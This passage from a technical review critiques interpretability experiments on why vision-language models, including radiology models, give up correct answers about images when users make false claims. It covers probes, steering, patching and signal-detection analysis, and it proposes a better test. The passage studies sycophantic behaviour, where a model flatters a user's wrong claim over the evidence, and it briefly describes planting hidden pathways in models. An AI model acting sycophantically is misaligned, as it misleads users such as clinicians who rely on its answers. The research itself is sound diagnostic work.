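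One steering experiment used a conflict direction, computed as the average activation for mismatched pairs minus the average for matched pairs, and added it at layers 25 to 31 with seven strengths from 0 to 20. If the model had computed the verdict CONTRADICTS internally but suppressed it in its output, amplifying this direction should have made the verdict appear. The rate of CONTRADICTS stayed at 0% at every strength. Between the lowest and highest strengths, SUPPORTS fell from 89.8% to 83.1% and INCONCLUSIVE rose from 8.5% to 16.9%.

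With the INCONCLUSIVE option removed to prevent hedging, the model answered CONTRADICTS for 3.0% of the normal X-rays with abnormal reports and for none of the other mismatches, compared with 1.3% of matched pairs. Patching image tokens between matched and mismatched prompts moved a probability readout of the mismatch by only 0.010 to 0.015. Text positions also attended slightly less to the image when the report did not match.

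Eldagla and colleagues infer that a mismatch between the user's claim and the image makes the model hedge and rely less on the image, and that there is no hidden answer for an intervention to recover. If they are right, pressing a model to reveal one would not help. They recommend strengthening the model's use of the image and getting it to express its uncertainty.

### Did the probe detect a mismatch?

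The argument starts from evidence that the models' activations contain information about the conflict. Eldagla and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last position's activations to distinguish matched from mismatched pairs. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen mismatched pair scores higher than a randomly chosen matched one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The four models' probes scored between 0.638 and 0.654. The similarity score of BiomedCLIP, a model that only rates how well an image and a text match, reached 0.595 on the InternVL2 test. This gap is small enough that it could be due to the probe's training on labelled pairs, which BiomedCLIP's score did not have.

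A probe could get the same result using only the report. The 738 matched pairs seem to use the same X-rays as the first two kinds of mismatch, since 257 + 481 = 738. If so, the reports divide as follows.

| | Normal report | Abnormal report |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 257 | 481 |
| Mismatched pairs | 481 | 257 |

A probe that ignored the X-ray and gave every normal report the higher score would rank a mismatched pair above a matched one with probability 0.652² = 0.425. It would tie the two pairs with probability 2 × 0.652 × 0.348 = 0.454, and a tie counts as half, so its AUC would be 0.425 + 0.227 = 0.652, almost exactly what the four probes achieved. Eldagla and colleagues list a text-only test as future work. Until someone runs that test, the probes are not good evidence that any of these models registered a conflict.

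The same imbalance would affect the steering direction if the researchers computed it from these pairs. The direction would then contain about 30% of the average difference between normal and abnormal reports. Adding it would partly make a report look more normal to the model, which is no reason to answer CONTRADICTS. InternVL2 may also hedge about any abnormal report, including correct ones, which could explain why it hedged most, at 14.8%, when a normal X-ray came with an abnormal report. However, Eldagla and colleagues do not give its rate of hedging on matched pairs.

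The patching result is also compatible with a readout that depends mainly on the report. Patching image tokens could have had an effect here only if the report came before the image or the X-rays differed. If the X-rays differed, replacing the whole image changed the readout by about one percentage point.

### Can these models read the X-rays?

Eldagla and colleagues never asked the models what an X-ray showed without a report, so the models may have had no correct answer for the report to displace. They acknowledge this gap and propose a capability check for future work.

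These models may have been unable to detect many of the abnormalities. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a test on CT and MRI scans, GPT-5 scored 27.5% on detecting abnormalities and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.8%, both worse than random guessing. On open-ended questions about pathology, most models scored below 20%. These scans differ from the ones Eldagla and colleagues used, and scores below chance may come partly from a habit of giving the same answer, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both newer than the four models they tested. Checking performance on chest X-rays would not be hard, because *ReXVQA* (2025), a large set of chest X-ray questions, already lists LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2-VL among its models.

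The design of *MC-CXR* (2026) makes failures easier to interpret. A radiologist confirms a finding on each X-ray and chooses one plausible but wrong finding for the misleading text to suggest. The model then names a finding, which shows whether it has followed the text. When the misleading source was a preliminary note, 83.9% to 93.0% of the switched errors in three models matched the suggested finding. A bare SUPPORTS verdict is much less informative, because a model can give it without interpreting the X-ray at all.

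A model that cannot detect the abnormality would produce most of the results Eldagla and colleagues observed. It would have no grounds for contradicting the report, steering would have no hidden verdict to amplify, and the model would default to SUPPORTS once the option to hedge was removed. Such a model might be called uncertain, but it would need better perception of X-rays, which more attention to image tokens that lack the finding would not provide.

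Output entropy, the direct measure of uncertainty, does not support their explanation either. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more words, and it did not distinguish mismatched from matched pairs (AUC 0.466, p = 0.242). However, entropy may be a poor measure of uncertainty here. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested eight ways of estimating uncertainty on twelve VLMs. When the researchers hid the correct option from multiple-choice questions, accuracy collapsed but the estimates barely changed.

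### A stronger test of what the model encodes

A probe trained to find the abnormality itself would be more useful than one trained to find a mismatch. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) built this kind of probe for the colour, material and shape of everyday objects. It applies the logit lens at each layer to the image tokens that cover an object. If a car is red, the score at each token is the share of other colour words that rank below "red". A simple classifier combines the scores from all layers. Together with a second probe that checks whether the object itself is encoded, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.95 in LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The image tokens came before the question, so the probe could not have picked up the answer from the text.

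When the models answered wrongly, the probes still found the correct attribute in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. These figures could be wrong in either direction, because a probe can react to a spurious cue or overlook information that is there. Veikherman and colleagues therefore calculated a lower bound on μ, the true share of errors in which the model encoded the evidence. Let n be the share of errors in which the probe finds nothing, and q the rate at which it finds nothing when the evidence really is missing. Errors without evidence alone contribute (1 − μ)q to n, so

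n ≥ (1 − μ)q, and therefore μ ≥ 1 − n/q.

Nobody can observe q directly, so they estimated it by making the relevant part of each picture harder to see, for example by blurring it, and measuring how often the probe then found nothing. Some evidence usually survives, so this rate, d, should be no higher than q, and 1 − n/d is a safe lower bound. For LLaVA, n is 15.6% and the published bound is 77.5%, which implies that d was about 69%.

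The researchers also increased the model's attention to the part of the picture containing the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the evidence as when it had not. The intervention therefore failed more often when the model seemed not to have encoded the answer, but it also failed on many errors where the evidence was present. If it fails on a single picture, the model may or may not have encoded the answer. The researchers found a high rate of encoded evidence for the colours and shapes of common objects, but this gives little indication of the rate for faint abnormalities on an X-ray.

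### Where steering could have missed

Even if InternVL2 detected both the abnormality and the conflict, the steering could still have failed because it was applied at layers 25 to 31. These layers are close to the end of the network, where the answer position may already have received the information it needs from the image and the report.

The steering strength may also have been too low. Even at a strength of 20, at most 3.4% of replies lacked a valid verdict, so the steering had not begun to damage the output. A sweep that stops before damage appears cannot show that stronger steering along the same direction would fail. Damage alone would not show that the direction was right, and Eldagla and colleagues report no comparison with random directions.

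The rise in hedging is weak evidence too. The published percentages fit a sample of 59 pairs, in which INCONCLUSIVE verdicts would have increased from 5 to 10. Even if no verdict changed from INCONCLUSIVE to something else, a sign test on the five changes gives p = 0.06. A rate of 0 in 59 has a 95% confidence interval that extends to 6.1%. A sample size that is a larger multiple of 59 would also fit the percentages, and would make both results stronger evidence.

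Counting verdicts also misses partial effects. Steering could have closed most of the gap between the SUPPORTS and CONTRADICTS logits without changing any reply, and Eldagla and colleagues suggest measuring logits in future.

The models may also avoid the word CONTRADICTS whatever the image shows. A model that can't decide between two verdicts should sometimes pick each, unless it is heavily biased towards one. InternVL2 hardly ever picked CONTRADICTS, and a bias that strong could hide a conflict it had detected. Small VLMs can reject false statements in other formats, as Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually did in Shah and colleagues' test. Eldagla and colleagues could have tested for this bias by pairing a chest X-ray report with a photograph of a car and checking whether any model answered CONTRADICTS.

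### A patch that could hardly have succeeded

Sometimes an experiment's design makes a null result almost certain. *Encoded but Disconnected* examined wrong answers in three VLMs, mostly to yes/no questions about whether an object was present. In 68.5% to 91.0% of the errors on POPE, the logit lens ranked the correct answer first at some middle layer. But patching a layer at one position changed no answers in LLaVA, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL, and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3. The paper concludes that the middle layers encode the correct answer but that this encoding does not influence the output.

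The choice of donors undermines that conclusion. Each donor had to be a question that the model answered correctly and whose correct answer differed from the recipient's. Suppose the model wrongly answered "no" to a recipient question whose correct answer is "yes". The donor's correct answer, which the model gave, is then "no". A patch that transferred the donor's answer perfectly would leave the output at "no", which counts as a failure in this experiment. The rule was meant to prevent a donor from supplying the right answer directly, but it also removed the main way a patch could have worked.

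The paper cites one attention head in InternVL3 as proof that the method can detect causal effects, because patching it corrected 16 of 50 answers in a follow-up test. Adding random noise of the same size to that head corrected 7 of 50, and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.056). Since the donors carried the wrong answer, these corrections probably came from disturbing the head.

In LLaVA, the encoded signal may be a general bias towards "yes" rather than visual information. The middle layers ranked the right answer first in at least 95% of the errors where that answer was "yes", but in fewer than 5% of those where it was "no". Layers biased towards "yes" for every picture would produce this pattern. Adding a middle layer's scores to the final logits corrected 122 of 142 wrong "no" answers and none of 51 wrong "yes" answers, as a constant push towards "yes" would. If the layers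 encode only this bias, patching them would transfer no information about the picture.

### How a labelling rule exaggerated visual sycophancy

Hong and Quan's 28.1% rate of visual sycophancy, where a model registers that a picture is blank but still invents an answer, comes from a revision of *To See or To Please*. The revision withdraws their earlier claim that this is the dominant failure, because that claim rested on a faulty labelling rule. The rule classified a model's reply to a black picture as an invention if it was more probable than fixed refusals such as "The image is completely black." But many replies were themselves refusals in other words, and a reply made of the model's own top choices is nearly always more probable than a fixed sentence. The rule classified 6,827 of the 6,828 cases it applied to as visual sycophancy, and 4,299 of them were refusals.

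The corrected version classifies each reply by its content. Hong and Quan recalculated the results from the original replies. The table shows the effect on five of the nine models, as a percentage of all cases.

| Model | Visual sycophancy, old rule | Visual sycophancy, corrected | Refusal, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 98.9 | 0.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.6 | 3.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95.3 | 40.1 | 55.2 |
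| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 70.3 | 4.3 | 66.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 79.9 | 71.8 | 8.1 |
| All nine models | 75.9 | 28.1 | 47.8 |

The old rule may also explain why one attempted repair failed. Hong and Quan took cases that the rule had classified as visual sycophancy and used DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its replies to real pictures over its replies to blank ones. Afterwards, the model invented answers for 99.7% of blank pictures, up from 45.8%. They suggest that it memorised the preferred text without using the image more. But by the corrected figures, about 65% of this model's supposed visual sycophancy cases were refusals. If the training cases had a similar mix, most of the replies it learned to avoid were refusals, which would explain why it stopped refusing.

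Hong and Quan also narrowed their claim about linear probes. In all nine models, the probes distinguished blank from real pictures with at least 99% balanced accuracy. In earlier versions of the paper, they took this as a sign that models preserve the visual evidence and then override it. In the revision, they claim only that the blank picture registers in the hidden layers. A probe can detect that a picture is not blank without any information about the colour of the car in it.

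A model's response to a blank picture also doesn't predict how it responds to a user's false claim. Qwen3-VL-8B refused to answer questions about nearly all blank pictures, yet in Ahmed and colleagues' test it abandoned more than half of its correct radiology answers after false user claims.

### How much weight a failure can bear

A failed intervention on a misled answer leaves at least six explanations open. Each calls for a different check.

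| Possible reason for the failure | Check |
|---|---|
| The model did not perceive the fact | Ask about it in a neutral run, and probe the image tokens for it |
| The model perceived the fact but left the conflict unresolved | Where the neutral answer is reliable, see whether the two answers' logits are close in the misled run |
| The direction represents something else | Compute it with the same texts in both groups, and compare it with random directions |
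| The layer or position was wrong | Repeat the intervention across layers and positions |
| The intervention was too weak | Increase its strength until the output breaks down, and record logits throughout |
| The model never uses the required answer | Test it on an obvious contradiction in the same format |

The value of a null result depends on how likely the intervention was to succeed if the model had been concealing its answer. Call this probability p, and suppose that concealment and its absence seemed equally likely beforehand. After the intervention fails, the probability of concealment is

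(1 − p)/(2 − p).

It falls from 50% to 9% if p = 0.9, but only to 44% if p = 0.2. An experimenter can estimate p by applying the same intervention to cases where the model can demonstrably give the correct answer but doesn't, for example because the prompt tells it not to. Eldagla and colleagues have no such cases. Testing more X-rays would not solve this, because a wrong direction, or a verdict the model doesn't use, would make the intervention fail on all of them.

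## Does a restored answer show that perception was intact?

When an intervention on the misled run restores the answer "red", that alone doesn't show that the model had perceived the car's color and suppressed it. The information behind "red" must also have come from the photograph, been present in the misled run before the intervention, and already been retrieved when the claim overrode it. Patching can supply the answer itself. Steering can't, but it can make the model reject the claim and guess. Either intervention can also make the model extract the color from the image only then, in which case it had suppressed nothing.

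### Patches that bring the answer with them

Copying the residual stream after the final layer at the last position from the neutral run into the misled run always restores the answer "red", and would do so even if the misled run's photograph were blank. A 100% restoration rate from this patch is therefore no evidence about what the misled run contained.

The objection is weaker for patches in earlier layers, where the donor has not yet computed an answer. The opinion heads that Chen and colleagues patched are in these layers, and the label-swapped run and the probes both suggested that patching them removed the user's opinion without inserting the right answer.

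However, both checks test for an answer letter. The label-swapped run has the same correct answer as the neutral run, under a different letter. A head that carried "helium" without a letter would leave that run's output unchanged, and a probe for letters could miss it. With images, a donor run on a green car would test for such a head.

Ablation avoids the problem because setting a head's output to zero adds nothing from another run. When Chen and colleagues removed opinion heads one after another, most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared and accuracy on neutral prompts hardly fell. They ranked the heads partly by how much removing them improved accuracy under a false opinion, which may exaggerate the effect. But removing the same few heads for every question can't insert the right answer to each one, so these text-only models must still have had the information needed to answer.

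Another option is to restore only a head's attention weights, as Sun and colleagues did, so that the content it copies still comes from the misled run. If the prompt lists the answer options, the objection still applies, because weights that favour the correct option already indicate the answer. This method would work better for heads that read image tokens directly, because weights that favour the car's bonnet determine where the head reads but don't supply the colour.

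### What one fixed vector cannot carry

A steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain "red" for one photograph and "green" for the next. Let C be the correct colour, H the misled run's activations just before steering, and Y the steered answer. Y depends only on H and the vector, and the vector is constant, so

I(Y; C) ≤ I(H; C),

where I(Y; C) measures how much the answer reveals about the correct colour. If steered answers match the correct colours across a varied set of photographs, the activations must have carried information about those colours before steering.

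This argument is stronger than any argument from patching, but it requires using the same layer and strength for every item. If an experimenter tries several strengths on each photograph and keeps whichever gives the right answer, that choice supplies information about the answer. The correct answers also need to vary, because a vector that always promotes "red" would score well on a set of mostly red cars.

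The information in H doesn't have to come from the image, either. In a two-turn conversation, as in most of the VISE tests from Zhou and colleagues, H includes the model's first answer. H also includes the user's claim. In most of these tests, that claim is always wrong, so it rules out one of the options.

### Correcting for guesses

If the user says the car is blue, a model that merely rejects "blue" and picks one of the other three colours at random will be right 33% of the time. Suppose that the steered model answers a share k of the misled items from information about the correct colour, and guesses among the other three options on the rest. The restoration rate is then

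R = k + (1 − k)/3, which gives k = (3R − 1)/2.

A restoration rate of 80% implies that k is 70%. Out of 100 misled answers, 70 are restored because of information and 10 by lucky guesses, while 20 change to another wrong colour. With m options, the guessing rate is 1/(m − 1), and the table shows how much this rate matters.

| Number of options | Restoration rate from rejecting the claim and guessing | Informed share implied by 80% restored |
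|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | no estimate possible |
| 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 4 | 33% | 70% |
| 5 | 25% | 73% |

The formula assumes that the steered model never repeats the claim, which is rarely true. Suppose that 50% of misled answers return to "red", 40% stay at "blue" and 10% move to another colour. The formula gives an informed share of 25% when applied to the 50%. But five in six of the 60% that moved away from "blue" are correct, which implies an informed share of 75% within that group. Experimenters therefore need to report all three percentages.

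A bigger problem is that models don't guess afresh each time. A model that cannot make out the colour may still give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, perhaps because it favours option (A) or tends to call cars red. Researchers usually keep only the items that the model answers correctly in the neutral run. If the model is guessing, these are the items on which its usual guess happens to be right, and that guess can return as soon as steering weakens the influence of the false claim. The restoration rate could then approach 100% without any perception. The 70% therefore estimates how often something in the run pointed to the right option, whether that was perception or a stable guess. Swapping the option letters reveals a preference for (A), but researchers have to change the picture to detect a preference for red.

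### Yes/no answers and the readiness to object

When a question has only two possible answers, rejecting a false claim is the same as answering correctly, so restoration rates can't show whether perception was intact. Steering may just make the model say "no" more often. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the study of human perception, separately measures this tendency and the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

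The experimenter needs true claims as well as false ones. Let H now be the share of false claims that the model rejects, and F the share of true claims that it rejects. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F), and criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes true claims from false ones better. A lower c means that it rejects claims more readily, whether or not they are true. The table shows an invented case in which steering changes only the criterion.

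| | Rejects false claims | Rejects true claims | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| After steering | 70% | 41% | 0.76 | −0.15 |

Steering leaves the model no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones, although an experiment with only false claims would show at least 40 of 70 misled answers (57%) restored. The model could distinguish the claims to some extent even without steering, so some information about the image was already reaching its answers. The restored answers add no further evidence of this, because the same change of criterion would raise the rejection of both true and false claims from 20% to 58% in a model that could not tell them apart (d′ = 0).

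*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) found a shift of this kind in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although no user made a claim. The model judged from photographs whether buildings were unsafe after an earthquake. The test set had 37 unsafe buildings and 28 others, and the model flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe ones. Adding a direction for fear, computed from emotional scenes without structural damage, raised this to 75.7%. The criterion fell by 1.515, but sensitivity also fell, by 0.493. These values imply that the model went from flagging none of the 28 other buildings to flagging 10 of them.

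Neither a random direction of the same length nor a direction for happiness had a significant effect. A steering effect can therefore be specific to one direction without improving what the model perceives. Steering only the perception stage, which processes the photographs before a separate reasoning stage, produced 94.4% of the effect, so acting during perception doesn't show that an intervention improved perception either.

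Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found that steering text-only models also moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. On a test of when to call a software tool, steering a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model raised its call rate from 37% to 55% and reduced its accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Training models on the correct answers moved the criterion but also raised sensitivity.

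Their main test pairs questions about the same tool, such as a humidifier in a dry room and in a dangerously wet one. A model that ignores the state of the room has the same margin between "yes" and "no" both times. A model that is only too willing to act may say "yes" both times, but with a larger margin for the dry room. An experimenter could test false claims the same way by showing a red car and then a blue one, each with the statement "The car is blue". Even if a steered model rejected the statement both times, a larger margin for the red car would show that the picture still influenced the model.

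Dong and colleagues also reversed the question, so that "no" meant acting. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". A steering vector might likewise restore the right answer, "no", to "Is the car blue?" but fail on "Is the user wrong about the car?", where the right answer is "yes".

A pure change of criterion should also shift every item's score by about the same amount. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports this pattern in base language models: when the models were told how common a category was, the log-odds of individual texts moved almost uniformly. If steering raises the margin for "no" equally on true and false claims, it has changed only the criterion. A larger rise on false claims would suggest that visual information now has more influence on the answer. The experimenter can also calculate the AUC of these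 margins, which measures sensitivity without assuming any particular distribution (*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, 2026).

Amplification needs the same check. In the MM-SY experiments, LLaVA-1.5 rejected very few false claims or true corrections before amplification, and amplifying its later layers raised both rejection rates by about 30 points. By the formulas above, c fell from 1.90 to 0.40 and d′ fell from 0.59 to 0.07. The drop in d′ is uncertain because d′ is imprecise when rates are close to zero, and because the true corrections and false claims followed different first answers. Still, these figures are no evidence that amplification made the model's objections more accurate.

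### Blank and swapped pictures

An experimenter can test whether a restored answer came from the picture by changing the picture and repeating the intervention with the same claim, vector and strength. If the answer came from the picture, it should change when the picture does. The table shows what a model would answer if the user always said that the car was blue.

| Picture | Model uses the picture | Model has a habitual guess of "red", or the patch carries "red" |
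|---|---|---|
| Red car | red | red |
| Green car | green | red |
| Blue car | blue | red |
| Blank | no consistent colour | red |

The user's claim is true of the blue car, so that case also tests whether the intervention merely makes the model reject whatever the user says. If a patched model answers "red" in all four cases, patching from a green-car donor can show which explanation in the last column is right.

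Swapped pictures also make guessing less likely to succeed. A model that guesses at random among the three colours other than blue will get both the red and the green car right only one time in nine, and a model that always guesses the same colour will never get both. Let P be the share of such pairs that the steered model gets right, and k the informed share, meaning the share it answers by using the picture. If random guessing is the only alternative to using the picture, then k = (9P − 1)/8. When P is 80%, k is 77.5%.

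Blank pictures measure how often the model would have found the right answer without seeing anything. If the steered model gives the original correct colour for a share g of blank pictures, the guessing correction becomes

k = (R − g)/(1 − g).

With R = 80% and g = 33%, the informed share is again 70%. If g rises to 60% because most of the objects have their expected colour, the share falls to 50%. Objects with their expected colour, such as yellow bananas, are therefore poor test objects.

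A blank picture is also an unusual input. Hong and Quan found that many models refuse to answer questions about blank pictures, so the experimenter may have to compare the logits of the answer options instead. If restoration fails on a blank picture, the blank may have disrupted the steering. Swapped pictures avoid these problems, as long as the model answers correctly about both versions in neutral runs.

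The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested eight wordings of its colour question on three models, and the same answer ranked first 93.9% of the time. But when "Which is bigger?" became "Which is smaller?", agreement fell to 48–54%, which may mean the models were responding to keywords. Colour is therefore a better property than relative size for testing whether a restored answer follows the picture.

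### Answers restored by an unusual route

An intervention can also restore the right answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how this can happen when the experimenter patches only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If v is a unit vector, the patched activation is

h′ = h(misled) + [v·h(neutral) − v·h(misled)] v.

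Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the neutral and misled runs, but later layers don't use it. The second is zero in both runs, but later layers would produce "red" if it rose above 1. The neutral activation is (4, 0), the misled one is (0, 0), and v is (1, 1)/√2. Patching the misled run along v changes its activation to (2, 2), so the answer becomes "red" even though neither run used the second coordinate. Copying the whole neutral activation would give (4, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

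The paper calls this an interpretability illusion. It gives an example from GPT-2, where a direction inside a feed-forward block seemed to encode the position of a name, although the block contributed almost nothing to the task. It also links the illusion to fact editing, which changes a model's weights to alter a single fact. Such edits can succeed in layers that do not store the fact, by activating a dormant pathway. Similarly, restoring "red" by changing one component does not show that the component held "red" before the change.

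Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition also classifies sound directions as illusions. In the original paper's toy network, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so x reaches the output only through the third unit. Patching that unit from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1 correctly changes the output to 5. But the proposed test first removes the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output. The patch then gives only 1.8, so the test classifies the direction as an illusion.

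Wu and colleagues also point out that the suspect directions in GPT-2 changed the answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model performed the task with 91.6% accuracy. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their criticism of the definition is convincing, but it doesn't mean that every successful direction is natural.

The choice of direction affects the risk. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its patches by arguing that they act on the residual stream, where the illusion is less likely, and that its subspaces were not chosen to maximise the effect of patching. An agreement direction computed as a difference of means in the residual stream has the same advantages. Directions trained to change the answer, such as the one between image and memory in *Seeing or Knowing?*, carry more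 risk.

Difference-of-means directions can still push activations outside their normal range. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this with difference-of-means patching, sparse autoencoders and trained subspaces. A simple example shows why it is hard to avoid. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius r around zero, so (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (r, 0) with that of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc.

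Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or causes changes that the experimenter does not notice. Whether the departure is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the pernicious cases. They planted hidden pathways in four text-only models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. Two common measures of distance from normal activations failed to identify these interventions. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", successes that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to normal activations than other successes did (AUC 0.21 to 0.46).

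A better test was to restrict later units to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output and check whether the restored answer survived. This test had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual units had left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal. A researcher could apply it to steering by restricting later units to their range in neutral runs where the model answers "red".

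In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one type of trained direction in a grammar task. These figures suggest that plain patching seldom depends on abnormal activations, but that trained directions may do so more often. The check can miss abnormal combinations, however.

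Backup heads, which compensate when another head is ablated, create a similar difficulty without any abnormal activations. If an experimenter ablates a head that carried "blue", a backup head might read the colour from the image and produce "red". The answer would depend on the image, but the backup head would not have retrieved "red" before the intervention.

The fixed-vector argument still holds. If steering with the same vector gives answers that match the car's colour as it varies across images, the activations contained the colour information, even if steering brought it to the output by an unusual route. But if the route was unusual, the restored answer is weak evidence that the model had retrieved "red" and then suppressed it.

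### Encoded, retrieved or suppressed

A colour is encoded if the image tokens carry information about it. It is retrieved if that information reaches the last position in a form that favours "red". It is suppressed if something then lowers the score of "red". When the claim follows the image, the image tokens are identical in the neutral and misled runs, so the misled run still encodes whatever the neutral run did. This doesn't show that the misled run retrieved the colour, and if the neutral answer was a lucky guess, the tokens may never have encoded it.

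The logits of colours that nobody mentioned can help separate these possibilities. Define

D = logit(red) − average of logit(green) and logit(white).

In the invented examples below, "blue" wins every misled run.

| Run | Red | Blue | Green | White | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Misled, "red" retrieved but outweighed | 10 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Misled, "red" not retrieved | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
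| Misled, "red" suppressed | 3 | 12 | 6 | 6 | −3 |

If the image tokens encode the car's colour, the answer can be restored in all three misled runs, but only the last run fits the explanation that the model detected red and then suppressed it. Measuring D requires no intervention, so it can't cause the model to read the image again. The measurement does need images of the same car in several colours, because a habitual preference for "red" would also raise D.

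Restoring the answer by intervening in an early layer can't show whether perception was intact, because later layers can still use the image tokens. In Chen and colleagues' Llama experiments, removing the user's opinion before layer 17 took effect before the model had retrieved any answer, so the model retrieved the correct answer only after the intervention. Amplification also leads to a new retrieval, because it is designed to change how much the model takes from the image.

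To test whether the restored answer depends on reading the image again, the experimenter can block all positions after the image from attending to the image tokens in every layer after the intervention. If "red" still returns, and the answer changes with the car's colour, the information had already passed from the image tokens to later positions. If "red" does not return, the restored answer depended on reading the image again. Applying the same block in a neutral run shows from which layer onwards the model can answer without attending to the image. Before that layer, a failure to restore "red" would be uninformative.

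### A test that could separate the three failures

The test needs photographs of objects without a typical colour, such as cars and mugs, each edited into four colours. The question lists those four colours in rotating order. The user's claim follows the picture and names the wrong colour, except in control runs, where the claim is true. Everything happens in one turn, so the model has no earlier answer to copy. The experimenter computes one steering vector from other objects and fixes its layer and strength before the test.

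1. Ask the neutral question about all four versions of each object, and record whether the answers follow the colour.
2. Train a colour probe on the image tokens of other objects and apply it to the test pictures.
3. Add the false claim and calculate D from the unmodified misled run, replacing "red" with the colour of each version.
4. Steer against the claim in a layer before retrieval begins, and check whether the answers follow the colour.
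5. Separately, leave the claim in place and increase attention to the image tokens that cover the object.

The three possible failures from the start of this account lead to different predictions.

| Measurement | Colour never encoded | Encoded but not retrieved | Retrieved but outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral answers | do not follow the colour | follow the colour | follow the colour |
| Probe on image tokens | chance | correct colour | correct colour |
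| D in the misled run, averaged over the four versions | about zero | about zero | clearly positive |
| Early steering against the claim | habitual guess returns | answers follow the colour | answers follow the colour |
| More attention to the object | no systematic gain | answers follow the colour | gain depends on the lead of the claimed colour |

A clearly negative D would suggest active suppression, which is a special case of the last column. Some objects will fall between columns. For example, if the claim only weakens retrieval, D should be positive but smaller than in the neutral run.

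The experimenter can test the measurements by deliberately causing each failure in neutral runs. Blurring the object until the model's accuracy drops to chance removes most of the colour information. Blocking attention from later positions to the image tokens leaves the colour encoded but prevents retrieval. Adding a constant to the logit of one wrong colour after the final layer leaves retrieval intact but makes the model answer with that colour. If the measurements don't distinguish these three artificial failures, the experimenter can't use them to explain why a user's false claim changed the answer from "red" to "blue".
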